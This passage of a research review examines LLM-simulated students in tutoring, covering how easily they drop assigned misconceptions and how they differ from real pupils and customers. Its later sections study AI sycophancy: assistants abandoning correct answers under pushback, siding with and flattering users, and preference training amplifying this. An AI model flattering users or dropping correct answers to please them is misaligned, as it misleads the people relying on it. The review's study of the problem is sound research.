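Suppose again that half the pupils who write 63 have slipped and half have the faulty rule. Telling them to try again corrects 90% of the slips but only 10% of the faulty rules, so the generic flip rate is 50%. If misaligned feedback does no better, and targeted feedback corrects 90% of the slips and 60% of the faulty rules, the targeted rate is 75% and the class scores 0.25. If all the pupils had slipped, all three rates would be 90% and the score would be 0.

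The Qwen and GPT-OSS models fit that profile almost exactly. They behave like able pupils who made a careless mistake, and nothing in the prompt rules this out, since it gave them a wrong answer to believe but no reason for believing it. The wrong answers were designed to come from misconceptions, so the flips are failures by the experimenters' standard. But a model that treated the mistake as a slip was still simulating a coherent student, though not the intended one.

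The wrong answer doesn't always identify the misconception, either. In the absolute-value problem, a pupil who treated |x + 1| as |x| + 1 and ignored the minus sign would also get 13, so the "misaligned" feedback wasn't obviously misaligned given the information the model had. This ambiguity can't fully explain the low scores, because they were just as low on Eedi, where the misaligned feedback came from a different wrong option to the same question.

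The experiment has no human baseline, but a partial one exists for pupils on the Eedi platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When pupils got a multiple-choice question wrong and received a pre-written hint specific to their mistake, they got the same question right on the next try 65.4% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33.3%, so if everyone who was still stuck guessed, only about 48% had worked it out. After a live chat with a human tutor, 91.2% got it right.

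The hint is roughly comparable to targeted feedback, after which six of the seven models flipped 90% to 98% of the time on Eedi questions. Llama-3.1-8B flipped 66% of the time, which is close to the pupils' rate. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and the pupils could see their options. Still, it suggests that most of these models are too easy to teach even when the teaching is good. SFS can't detect this because it counts every flip after targeted feedback as a success. The trial had no groups that heard only "try again" or received the wrong hint, so nobody knows what SFS real pupils would get.

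Collecting such a baseline looks feasible. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how people in online debates changed their views after reading messages from their peers with how models playing those people changed theirs. Of the six main models, only Llama-3.3-70B erred systematically in one direction, but the others still differed considerably from the individuals they were imitating. A study of simulated pupils would likewise have to compare individuals as well as class averages.

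Even without a baseline, SFS improves on measures that check only whether teaching works. Yang and colleagues, for example, score their student simulator partly on guidance responsiveness, which is whether it gives the corrected response after reading the tutor's guidance. A student that re-solved the problem after any correction would presumably score well on that measure.

Do and colleagues acknowledge that human-written feedback and human judgements would strengthen their findings. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the feedback, classified the replies and was one of the models under test. It had the right answer while writing, so some of the misaligned feedback may have contained useful hints. This could have reduced the measured difference between targeted and misaligned feedback. Such hints can't explain the generic results, because the generic feedback was a fixed sentence or two that contained none.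 However, the teacher's closing question may have raised all three rates by prompting the student to reconsider.

### When the prompt contains the misconception

The obvious fix is to tell the model which misconception it has. Later studies have done this, but none has repeated the three-way test in a way that settles whether it works.

In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini played students with assigned misconceptions and solved a new problem after five turns of tutoring. Without tutoring, it got only 6.6% of these problems right, so it could stay in role when nobody taught it. The researchers then gave the tutor either the student's true misconception or a different one of the same broad type. The student succeeded 76.6% of the time with the true diagnosis and 80.8% with the false one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This again looks like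 a student giving up its misconception at any correction, but the experiment changed what the tutor knew, which may not have changed what it taught. The tutors were fairly small models and may have given the same lesson regardless of the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues leave both explanations open, along with the possibility that the judge missed real differences.

Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) got the opposite result in *AdaTutor*. Their simulator keeps an explicit record of which skills the student has mastered, lacks or misunderstands. After each tutor message, one model call updates the record and a second uses it to write the student's reply. They tried five kinds of feedback on 40 cases, half with misconceptions and half with missing knowledge. The record changed in all 40 cases after relevant feedback, and in none after a request to retry, irrelevant information, a correction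 aimed at another skill, or the answer alone.

This perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt for the first call says to leave the record alone after a retry request, irrelevant feedback or a bare answer. The test mainly confirms that Qwen2.5-32B can follow this rule. Even so, it counts against the conclusion Do and colleagues drew from their second prompt, that the failure is intrinsic to simulation by prompting. Prompting can produce selective updating, at least if a separate step decides what the student has learned before the model writes anything. Getting the reply to match the record is harder. In a larger sample of replies after tutoring, an LLM judge found that only 61% were consistent with every gap and misconception that the student was meant to have. (Do and colleagues also went on to train models directly for a higher SFS, with some success.)

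Nobody appears to have published the contrastive test on the newest commercial models. The closest evidence is in the rest of the work by Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, who replayed their subtraction and science cases with models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. The more capable models generally broke role less often. This goes against the pattern in the 2026 tests on Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS, and the prompts may explain why. Xu and colleagues' prompts described the pupil's knowledge and misconceptions in detail, so models that were better at following instructions could use that detail to stay in role. When the prompt supplies only a wrong answer, being better at maths mostly helps the model correct it.

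More reasoning didn't bring the same improvement. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke role slightly less often on isolated questions but slightly more often in conversation. Qwen3-80B-Thinking did no better than its non-reasoning counterpart, and perhaps a little worse.

The replayed cases can't show whether newer models update selectively. They came from failures of GPT-5.3-chat, which puts that model at a disadvantage. The subtraction exercise was also meant for teachers to practise drawing out a pupil's thinking, so its prompt told the pupil not to learn borrowing even if taught it. A model that ignored every explanation would therefore have passed.

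## How simulated students' conversation differs from real students'

The experiments on giving up misconceptions did not include real students for comparison. Other researchers have compared simulated students' messages with real ones, and not every difference suggests compliance. Students simulated by prompting are right too often, stay attentive and rarely give up. But they reply with a plain "okay" less often than real students do, and they ask more questions.

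### Predicting a pupil's next message

Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using about 1,900 chats from the Eedi platform. In each chat, a trained tutor helps a British middle-school pupil with a multiple-choice maths question. The researchers gave a model a real chat up to some point, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared that message with the pupil's own.

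The researchers compared the messages on six dimensions. The dialogue act is whether a message answers a maths question, says that the pupil doesn't understand, seeks information, acknowledges the tutor or goes off topic. Correctness is whether the real and simulated pupils were both right or both wrong. Error match, which applies only when the real pupil was wrong, is whether the simulated pupil made the same mistake. Knowledge acquisition is how much each message changes a separate model's estimate of what the pupil has mastered. Language covers similarity in meaning and wording. The last dimension is how well the simulated message leads into the tutor's real reply, measured by the probability that a model trained on the tutors' messages gives to that reply.

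Scarlatos and colleagues took their plain prompt from the ETH training loop with minimal changes, but ran it on GPT-4.1 instead of Llama. A second version also gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the real pupil behaved in the same chat it was simulating. For the fine-tuned simulators, they trained small Llama models on real pupils' messages. They then trained these models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to move a model towards the preferred one. The preferred message was the one that scored closer to the real pupil's, and no one rated how helpful it was.

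| Simulator | Same act | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the real chat | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 68% | 58% | 5% |

Fine-tuning also brought the simulated messages closer to the real ones in language, knowledge acquisition and how well they led into the tutor's reply. The plain prompt beats the fine-tuned models only on correctness, where its lead is misleading.

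### Right too often

Prompted students answer correctly more often than real pupils, and this raises their correctness score. Real pupils usually answer a tutor's questions correctly, so a simulator that nearly always gives the right answer will usually match them. The fine-tuned models also answered correctly too often, but by a smaller margin.

The error column is more revealing. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the real pupil only about one time in fifty. In one chat, the real pupil had to put −5, −8, 7 and −6 in descending order and thought −5 was the biggest. A simulated pupil reproduces this error only if it also picks −5, because 7 is correct and −8 is a different mistake.

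Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score 100%, because two real pupils could reach the same point in a chat and make different mistakes. Nobody knows how often they would make the same one. The cheat sheet often described the pupil's errors outright, but GPT-4.1 still reproduced only 19% of them, which suggests that missing information is only part of the problem.

Three people who had taught or tutored maths checked a smaller set of messages by hand. They found error matches of 4% for the plain prompt, 6% for the fine-tuned model after DPO and 24% for the cheat sheet. Those figures fit 2, 3 and 12 matches out of 49 mistakes, so the fine-tuned model probably beat the plain prompt by a single message.

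Even with a real pupil's record in its prompt, a newer model still failed to match most of that pupil's errors. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, collected the earlier answers and chats of 670 pupils and gave them to GPT-5.4 in several forms. It matched between 8% and 11% of the pupils' errors. A small Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on real chats matched 10% without seeing any pupil's history. Their best system, in which one model learned to write a profile of the pupil and another learned to act on it, reached 15%. GPT-4.1 was tested on different chats, so these numbers don't show how much better GPT-5.4 is.

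Simulated students also give too many right answers outside conversation. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* that strong models with no special instructions outperformed the average student at every grade. Telling the models to perform at a given grade changed their results, but no combination of model and prompt matched real students across subjects and grades.

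### Fewer okays, more questions

Scarlatos and colleagues found that prompted students gave fewer bare acknowledgements, such as "okay", than real students did. They also went off topic less, said less often that they didn't understand, and sought information more often. Their over-compliance therefore can't just mean saying "okay" to everything, because by that measure they were less compliant than real students.

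Part of this difference may come from the labelling, which allowed only one act per message. GPT-4.1, prompted to play a student and given an example chat to imitate, averaged about 11 words a message, compared with 4 for real pupils, and a longer message can contain more than one act. For example, a simulated pupil that writes "Okay, that makes sense, but how do I know which one is bigger?" has acknowledged the tutor, just as a real pupil does by writing "ok", but the message probably counts as seeking information.

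A pupil who asks a sensible question at every step is following the lesson closely, as most tutors would like, so asking more questions isn't the same as resisting. Among real pupils, 62% of messages were three words or shorter.

The shortage of "I don't understand" is closer to what over-compliance would produce. But the researchers didn't compare what the simulated students claimed to understand with what they could do, as Person and colleagues did for undergraduates, so these counts don't show how often a simulated student's claim to understand is false.

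No one counted how often the students followed directions, either. In one example, a tutor offered to leave the pupil to enter an answer "if you're happy with this". The real pupil wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini, playing the pupil, wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Both agreed, but only the simulated pupil thanked the tutor and announced the next step.

Fine-tuning fixed much of this but introduced a different distortion. The fine-tuned students acknowledged the tutor, wandered off topic and admitted confusion at close to the real rates, but they hardly ever asked for information, and after DPO they averaged just over two words a message. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect the messages were so short because they always took the model's most likely wording, and a pupil's most likely reply is very short. The simulated students also sounded much alike, whereas some real pupils are chatty and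 others sound helpless throughout.

### What teachers noticed

Teachers notice differences that counts like these don't measure. Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored students played by GPT-3.5, in an average of 35 chats each. Ten of them found the simulated students rather attentive. Eight said that some of their own pupils give up or go quiet when stuck, but the simulated ones didn't. One teacher remembered that the simulated students always made another attempt. Another said a human student wouldn't "immediately abandon a solution they've come up with".

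The simulated students' behaviour was more mixed in the chats than the interviews might suggest, and they did not always give in. The 12 teachers interviewed were among 90 who produced 2,861 chats and rated how typical each one was of a sixth-grader. Of the group's 377 written comments, 51 mentioned repetitive answers, and six of the 44 teachers who commented were frustrated by a student stuck on the same solution. GPT-3.5 had been prompted to believe in its wrong solution, and it was much weaker at maths than current models, so it may often have been unable to re-solve the problem.

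The teachers rated 79% of the chats as typical. The student's confusion was resolved in 83% of those chats, compared with 43% of the untypical ones, so students seemed more realistic to teachers when their confusion was resolved. The teachers may be right, since most sixth-graders with a patient tutor and one problem to solve presumably do end up understanding it. But this makes a teacher's overall impression a poor test for over-compliance, because a student who is convinced a bit too easily will probably still seem typical.

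The simulated students also talked too much. They produced 68% of the words in their chats, while students in several collections of human teaching produced between 12% and 34%. The comparison is rough because those collections came from maths classes and language tutoring. Judging by message lengths, real pupils wrote about 22% of the words in the Eedi chats, which is within that range.

The older model seems to have asked too few questions when simulating students, whereas GPT-4.1 asked too many. Martynova and colleagues recommend that developers encourage simulated students to ask more questions. Asking too many may therefore be specific to certain models and prompts, and there is less reason to expect it in all simulated students than there is to expect too much attentiveness.

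Even simulated students prompted to be inattentive don't always stay that way. In *TutorUp* (Pan, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025), 16 novice tutors practised on groups of bored, tired or unconfident children played by GPT-4o. The developers prompted the model to change a student's behaviour gradually, because they had seen disengaged students suddenly give detailed answers. Two tutors still found the children too smart or too simple in character, but most thought them fairly realistic. The children were not always compliant, since some tutors complained that they did not become more engaged in response to the recommended strategies.

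### Does a persona wear off?

Cao et al. (2026) warn that simulated learners may behave like assistants or experts, and may drift as a conversation goes on. If they drift towards compliance, a simulated student could begin with a convincing misconception but be too easily persuaded by the tenth turn.

In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) suggest that a simulated student with severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may gradually become more focused, organised and compliant, because training has rewarded the model for such responses. Their experiment measured something narrower. Five models played students with strong, moderate or weak symptoms in nearly 4,000 nine-turn conversations, including a workplace version. After every third turn, the simulated student completed a questionnaire about its own symptoms. Three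 of the five models also scored the symptoms visible in the latest three turns from 0 to 36, without knowing the assigned persona.

In open conversation about the school day, raters' scores for students with strong symptoms fell by 4.0 points between the first and last checkpoints, and scores for those with moderate symptoms fell by 2.8. The students' descriptions of themselves barely changed. When the researchers replaced the open conversation with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the drop for students with strong symptoms was 0.1 points.

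There is therefore good evidence for a drift in visible symptoms, but not for a drift towards compliance. The conversation partner in the open version was a neutral listener told not to share opinions or influence the student, so the student had no corrections to accept. Mentioning fewer lost worksheets doesn't make a student more obedient. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer another explanation, that later parts of an open conversation may contain fewer occasions to mention the symptoms. The fixed questions kept creating such occasions, which fits this explanation, though they may also have reminded the models of their role.

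Whichever explanation is right, asking a simulated student whether it still has its misconception is a weak check, because it can describe its persona correctly while no longer acting it out.

In the Eedi chats, prompted students resembled real pupils more as the conversation went on. But the model was continuing a real pupil's words each time, which kept bringing its replies closer to that pupil's. During tutor training, a simulated student reads its own earlier replies instead. The closest evidence on drift with a teacher still comes from the replayed subtraction lessons by Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska. Seeing the earlier conversation made the simulated pupil break role more often, but the lessons don't track a student from turn to turn.

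### Customers who cooperate

Researchers who build customer-service agents have the same problem, and they have made comparisons that nobody has made for pupils. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then gave the same tasks and the same agent to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode", and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one.

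Their counts suggest why. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When things went badly, people complained, while simulators politely tried another approach. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, which resembles the prompted pupils' extra questions. A cooperative model can apparently sound hesitant without being harder to deal with.

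The agent did worse than it did with people only when paired with simulators that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated task instructions, not to greater realism. Neither a low nor a high success rate proves that a simulator is faithful.

The people in that experiment were playing customers and had been told what to want, so they had little reason to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used real customers, parents who had chatted with an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service, some of whom went on to pay. As in the Eedi comparison, a model continued the real conversation from a chosen point. Another model classified the real and simulated replies by how close the customer seemed to buying.

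Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of real replies showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones. Simulated replies suggested more often that the parent was considering a purchase (40.1%, compared with 21.9% of real replies), but the share suggesting that the parent was about to decide was 4.3% in both. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much it cost. The gap in apparent interest depended on what the agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of real replies and 75% of simulated ones suggested that the parent was considering a purchase, while after a neutral question the two differed by about one percentage point.

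Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding), the original simulator overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.40 and buyers' interest by 0.09. With the new instruction, it overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.10 and understated buyers' interest by 0.19. The difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

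This conclusion seems too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show a gap. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to write "busy" and leave while the other is about to ask the price and buy. A simulator that sees only the conversation can't distinguish them. At best, it can produce both replies at the right rate, which makes it look too keen for the first parent and too reluctant for the second. The average error across both groups is better evidence of excessive cooperation, and the instruction reduced it from +0.24 to −0.04. For this service, a sentence in the prompt may have fixed most of the problem on average. Prompting isn't dependable, though. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of the simulator's behaviours moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance to them got worse.

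### From customers to pupils

Simulated students are probably too patient, as simulated customers are. Models playing customers in English and in Chinese underplayed frustration or refusal, and the teachers noticed the same about simulated pupils. The sizes of the effects in customer service don't carry over to tutoring, and cooperation helps a tutor in a different way. A customer who volunteers an order number gives the agent a fact the agent needs. A pupil can volunteer their working, and a simulated pupil that writes out every step shows the tutor exactly where the error is. The tutor would have to find the error themselves if a real pupil wrote only "63".

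A simulated student can re-solve the problem and reach the right answer on its own, and the tutor gets the credit. Simulated customers have no clear counterpart to this, because even a very agreeable customer can't change a booking without the agent. The customer studies therefore leave out what may be the largest source of undeserved success for a tutor.

A pupil who walks away still has the misconception, so a tutor has to notice boredom and discouragement before that happens. A good sales agent, by contrast, might let a customer go, because leaving may be a sensible decision. The ETH loop gives the tutor no practice at keeping a pupil from leaving, because only the tutor or the 16-turn limit can end the conversation.

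## Whether preference training makes simulated students compliant

The usual explanation for cooperative simulated students and customers is the training that makes chat assistants pleasant to use. It runs as follows:

1. Preference training rewards a model for agreeing with the user.
2. In a simulated lesson, the tutor's messages reach the student model in the place where a user's messages normally go.
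3. The habit of pleasing the user therefore becomes a habit of pleasing the tutor.
4. A prompt to act like a struggling student doesn't remove the habit.

All of this is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from assistants, survey respondents and customers, and very little from simulated students.

### How a rater's taste becomes a model's habit

Suppose a user writes, "I make 82 − 25 equal 63. Is that right?" One response congratulates the user and another politely corrects the answer. A rater who wants to be supportive, or who has made the same mistake, may choose the congratulations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities.

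In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) followed such a bias through the rest of training mathematically. Developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. In the most common version, a response that wins 60% of comparisons scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than its rival. Training then favours high-scoring responses while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. In the ideal case,

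new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where β says how hard the training pushes. If the model originally agreed with the mistake 20% of the time, it now agrees 27% of the time when β is 1 and 65% of the time when β is 5. A mild preference among raters has become a strong habit.

Preference training doesn't always make agreement more common, even when raters mostly prefer it. Suppose raters compare ten equally likely agreeing responses with one correction. They prefer nine of the ten to the correction 55% of the time, but the last is so bad that they prefer it only 10% of the time. The agreeing responses then score slightly less than the correction on average, so very gentle training makes agreement rarer. Harder training makes it more common, because it concentrates on the best-scoring responses and the bad one stops mattering. The formula also only amplifies what the model already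 does, so a model that never agreed with the mistake still wouldn't after training.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Even so, a model trained with reinforcement learning on such a reward was more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned version.

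The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that a preference signal can change how agreeable a model is, although the update contained other changes too.

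Preference training may make a model sycophantic even when raters don't favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn sycophancy from preference data on neutral subjects, depending on which model wrote the responses. The test was whether the trained model abandoned correct answers after messages like "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

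### Assistants agree before anyone rates them

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, sided with the user on matters of opinion, and flattered or indulged people who asked for personal advice.

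| Behaviour | Model | Pretrained only | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Takes the user's side | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
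| Indulges the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered another four. The net change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. Instruction tuning made a far bigger difference to opinions and advice. A later stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also made a far bigger difference for OLMo 3, raising its score for siding with the user from 81.8% to 93.5%.

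Abandoning an answer under pushback is the closest of these behaviours to what a simulated student does, and the models that had only been pretrained did it most. The pushback may not have caused some of these changes, since a pretrained model can change its answer for no particular reason. But the behaviour is hard to attribute to preference training, because it was more common before that training.

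This doesn't contradict the mathematics. SmolLM3 already took the user's side on 92% of opinion questions after instruction tuning, so preference training had little room to increase that rate. Preferences may also have reached these models indirectly, because developers often have existing assistants write the examples for instruction tuning, and those assistants have usually had preference training. All three developers used methods that learn directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, so the results may not carry over to a company that trains a much larger model on its users' ratings.

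The finished assistant is clearly sycophantic, but preference training probably isn't the only cause, and it wasn't the main cause in these three models.

### The tutor in the user's place

The input to a chat model labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions, which in a simulated lesson usually tell the model to act as a student. The tutor's messages are labeled as the user's, and the model writes the student's replies as the assistant. In their feedback test, Do and colleagues instead quoted the teacher in the user's message and asked what the student would say.

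Preference training doesn't necessarily make the model try to please the tutor. The developer has asked for a student with a misconception, while the tutor wants the right answer. A model that had learned above all to satisfy its developer would keep the misconception, so its obedience could make the simulated student stubborn. The argument for compliance depends on the model putting the tutor's wishes first because the tutor has the user's label.

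Xu and colleagues replayed subtraction and science lessons in two versions, which gives a rough test of whether labeling the teacher's messages as the user's matters. One version presented the earlier conversation as ordinary user and assistant messages, and the other put it in the system message. With GPT-5.3-chat, the simulated pupil broke role in 88.3% of the subtraction cases when the teacher's earlier messages had the user label and in 90.0% when they didn't. In science the figures were 37.3% and 47.1%. The label on the earlier messages therefore seems to make little difference, or even to reduce role-breaking slightly. However, the final question still came separately, so this doesn't test moving the tutor out of the user role entirely.

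Another approach is to train a model for the user's side of the conversation from the start. To build UserLM, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model learned to write the person's messages from a general description of what the person wanted, and it also learned when people stop replying.

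They then tested UserLM and several assistants prompted to play the user in two situations. In one, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for the larger UserLM. In the other, the assistant can't answer the user's question and proposes a different topic. GPT-4o abandoned its original question 29% of the time, compared with 5% for UserLM.

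Naous and colleagues suggest that prompted assistants accept the change of topic because they are sycophantic. That seems reasonable, but three of the four assistants they prompted were more likely to fail by answering the question they had asked as the user. This looks more like re-solving, because the answer shows knowledge that the role didn't include. Answering may still be a kind of helpfulness, since the assistant did ask.

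UserLM differs from GPT-4o in too many ways to show which part of GPT-4o's training was responsible. In the same work, Naous and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving pretrained models and finished assistants the same training on users' messages. The former assistants predicted real users' words less well. A million training examples didn't fully erase the effects of assistant training. The larger assistant was also a worse starting point than the smaller one.

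### Before and after assistant training

Other researchers have compared how well pretrained models and the assistants made from them simulate people, though usually not students. In the largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each person's responses in transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. Pretrained models predicted responses better than their assistant versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but in one model family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Simulated students may therefore become less realistic as developers build them on newer assistants.

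The difference is easier to see in conversation. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models play travellers planning a trip, each with a private list of wishes. When the travel assistant opened by asking how they were, a real traveller and a pretrained model both said only that they were fine. The instruction-tuned model added that it was in town for the day and wanted outdoor seating and places that were careful about COVID. Across model families, the instruction-tuned travellers stated 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people. These models also tended to repeat the exact wording of their lists, which made their wishes easier to count. A simulated pupil with the same habit would explain its whole faulty method before the tutor asked.

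*SimBench* (2025) found that pretrained models are generally more accurate than instruction-tuned models on questions that divide people, and less accurate on questions where people agree. This is worrying for tutoring, because pupils who made a careless mistake would presumably respond differently to "try again" than classmates with a real misconception.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They found that pretrained models playing survey respondents reproduced the spread of real opinions better than assistants did, although the assistants were generally better at estimating that spread when asked directly. They suggest that an assistant asked to play someone may be playing an assistant who is playing someone, so the assistant's own character shows in the role. This could explain why a simulated student thanks the tutor for every correction.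 They also mention a simpler explanation, that training only makes the model's output less varied, and they leave open which stage of training is responsible.

The other comparisons don't answer that question either. A finished assistant has usually had both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing it with a pretrained model can't separate their effects. None of these studies measured how readily a simulated person gives in to a correction. In the position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) call sycophancy "a direct consequence of instruction-tuning", but they say the simulation studies they reviewed didn't explicitly discuss sycophancy.

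Pretrained models don't always simulate people well without further training, however. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found, in an experiment it calls preliminary, that a small pretrained Qwen model was closer to real users than its assistant version on a writing task. But in Naous and colleagues' data, the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama predicted real users' messages worse than the assistant version did until it was trained on such messages.

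### How much a prompt can undo

The claim that prompting can't remove the habit depends on what the prompt says. The plain prompt that Scarlatos and colleagues tested tells the model to act "as much like a student as possible". It doesn't mention being confused, bored or hard to convince, so a model that plays a bright, attentive student is still following the prompt.

More specific prompts change behaviour, but only to a degree. Simulated customers, for example, became much less keen on average once the prompt allowed them to be impatient. Naous and colleagues told their prompted assistants to make occasional typos, avoid long messages and reveal things gradually. Even so, software for detecting AI text gave GPT-4o's messages only a 3% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM's and 90% for messages from real users.

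Making a model behave like a particular person is harder still. Binz and colleagues added details such as a person's age, education and questionnaire answers to the prompt, but this hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's responses. The same was true of pretrained models, so assistant training can't be the whole reason. Prompting seems able to make simulated students less compliant on average, but less able to make each one resist the corrections that the corresponding real student would resist.

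### Three other explanations

Simulated students may be compliant because the model has too much expert knowledge. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* argues that a model can't "unknow" a method of solving a problem, so its expertise still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. Instruction tuning may also be enough to cause compliance without any preference ratings, since "try again" is an instruction and the model has been trained to follow instructions. Another possible cause is that the training data contains too few examples of people who resist. Chen suggests that losing interest, stalling and disappearing are largely absent from the data that developers use to train assistants. Stubborn pupils could be similarly rare in that data and in pretraining text, though nobody seems to have counted them.

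These explanations predict different things, at least in their pure forms.

| Explanation | When high flip rates appear | If the tutor pushes a wrong answer | If the tutor only repeats the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training rewards agreement | After preference training | The student accepts it | The misconception stays |
| The model can't set its knowledge aside | As soon as the model can solve the problem | The student gives the right answer anyway | The misconception often disappears |
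| Instruction tuning teaches obedience | After instruction tuning | The student accepts it if told to | The misconception stays |
| Training text has few stubborn pupils | Already after pretraining | The student accepts it | The misconception stays |

The simulated students' excess knowledge best explains the detailed results of the feedback test. They gave the right answer even when the teacher's feedback addressed the wrong mistake, and they seldom gave in without an explanation. The replayed lessons also support this explanation. Xu and colleagues sorted the cases in which people had noticed a simulated pupil going beyond its assigned knowledge. In the subtraction lessons, 66.9% involved knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had. Only 12.4% involved the pupil noticing its own misconception or learning from the teacher when it had been told not to. The teachers' choice of questions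 affects these shares, so they don't show which kind of failure is easier to trigger.

Kang and colleagues say that pretrained models also struggle to respond as if they lacked knowledge they have, which this explanation predicts. They add that these models reproduce many typical human errors, but less often than people make them. Saying that models can't simulate ignorance is probably too strong, since some keep a misconception quite well when the prompt describes it and nobody corrects them.

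The idea that instruction tuning makes models obedient fits the results from the three open models, at least for opinions and advice. It fits the pushback results less well, because instruction tuning made those models less likely to abandon a correct answer. The idea that the training text contains too few stubborn people fits the pushback results better, because the pretrained models gave in most. But it doesn't explain why a simulated student should move to the right answer when the teacher's explanation points to a different one.

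These causes can also work together. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) asked OpenAI models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's suggestion such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. GPT-4.1 changed its answer to one the student had mentioned in only 6.2% of cases, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano did so in 18.8%. Arvin thinks stronger models may be better at recognising implausible suggestions. So a capable model's tendency to agree with the student, whatever its cause, is often too weak to override what the model knows.

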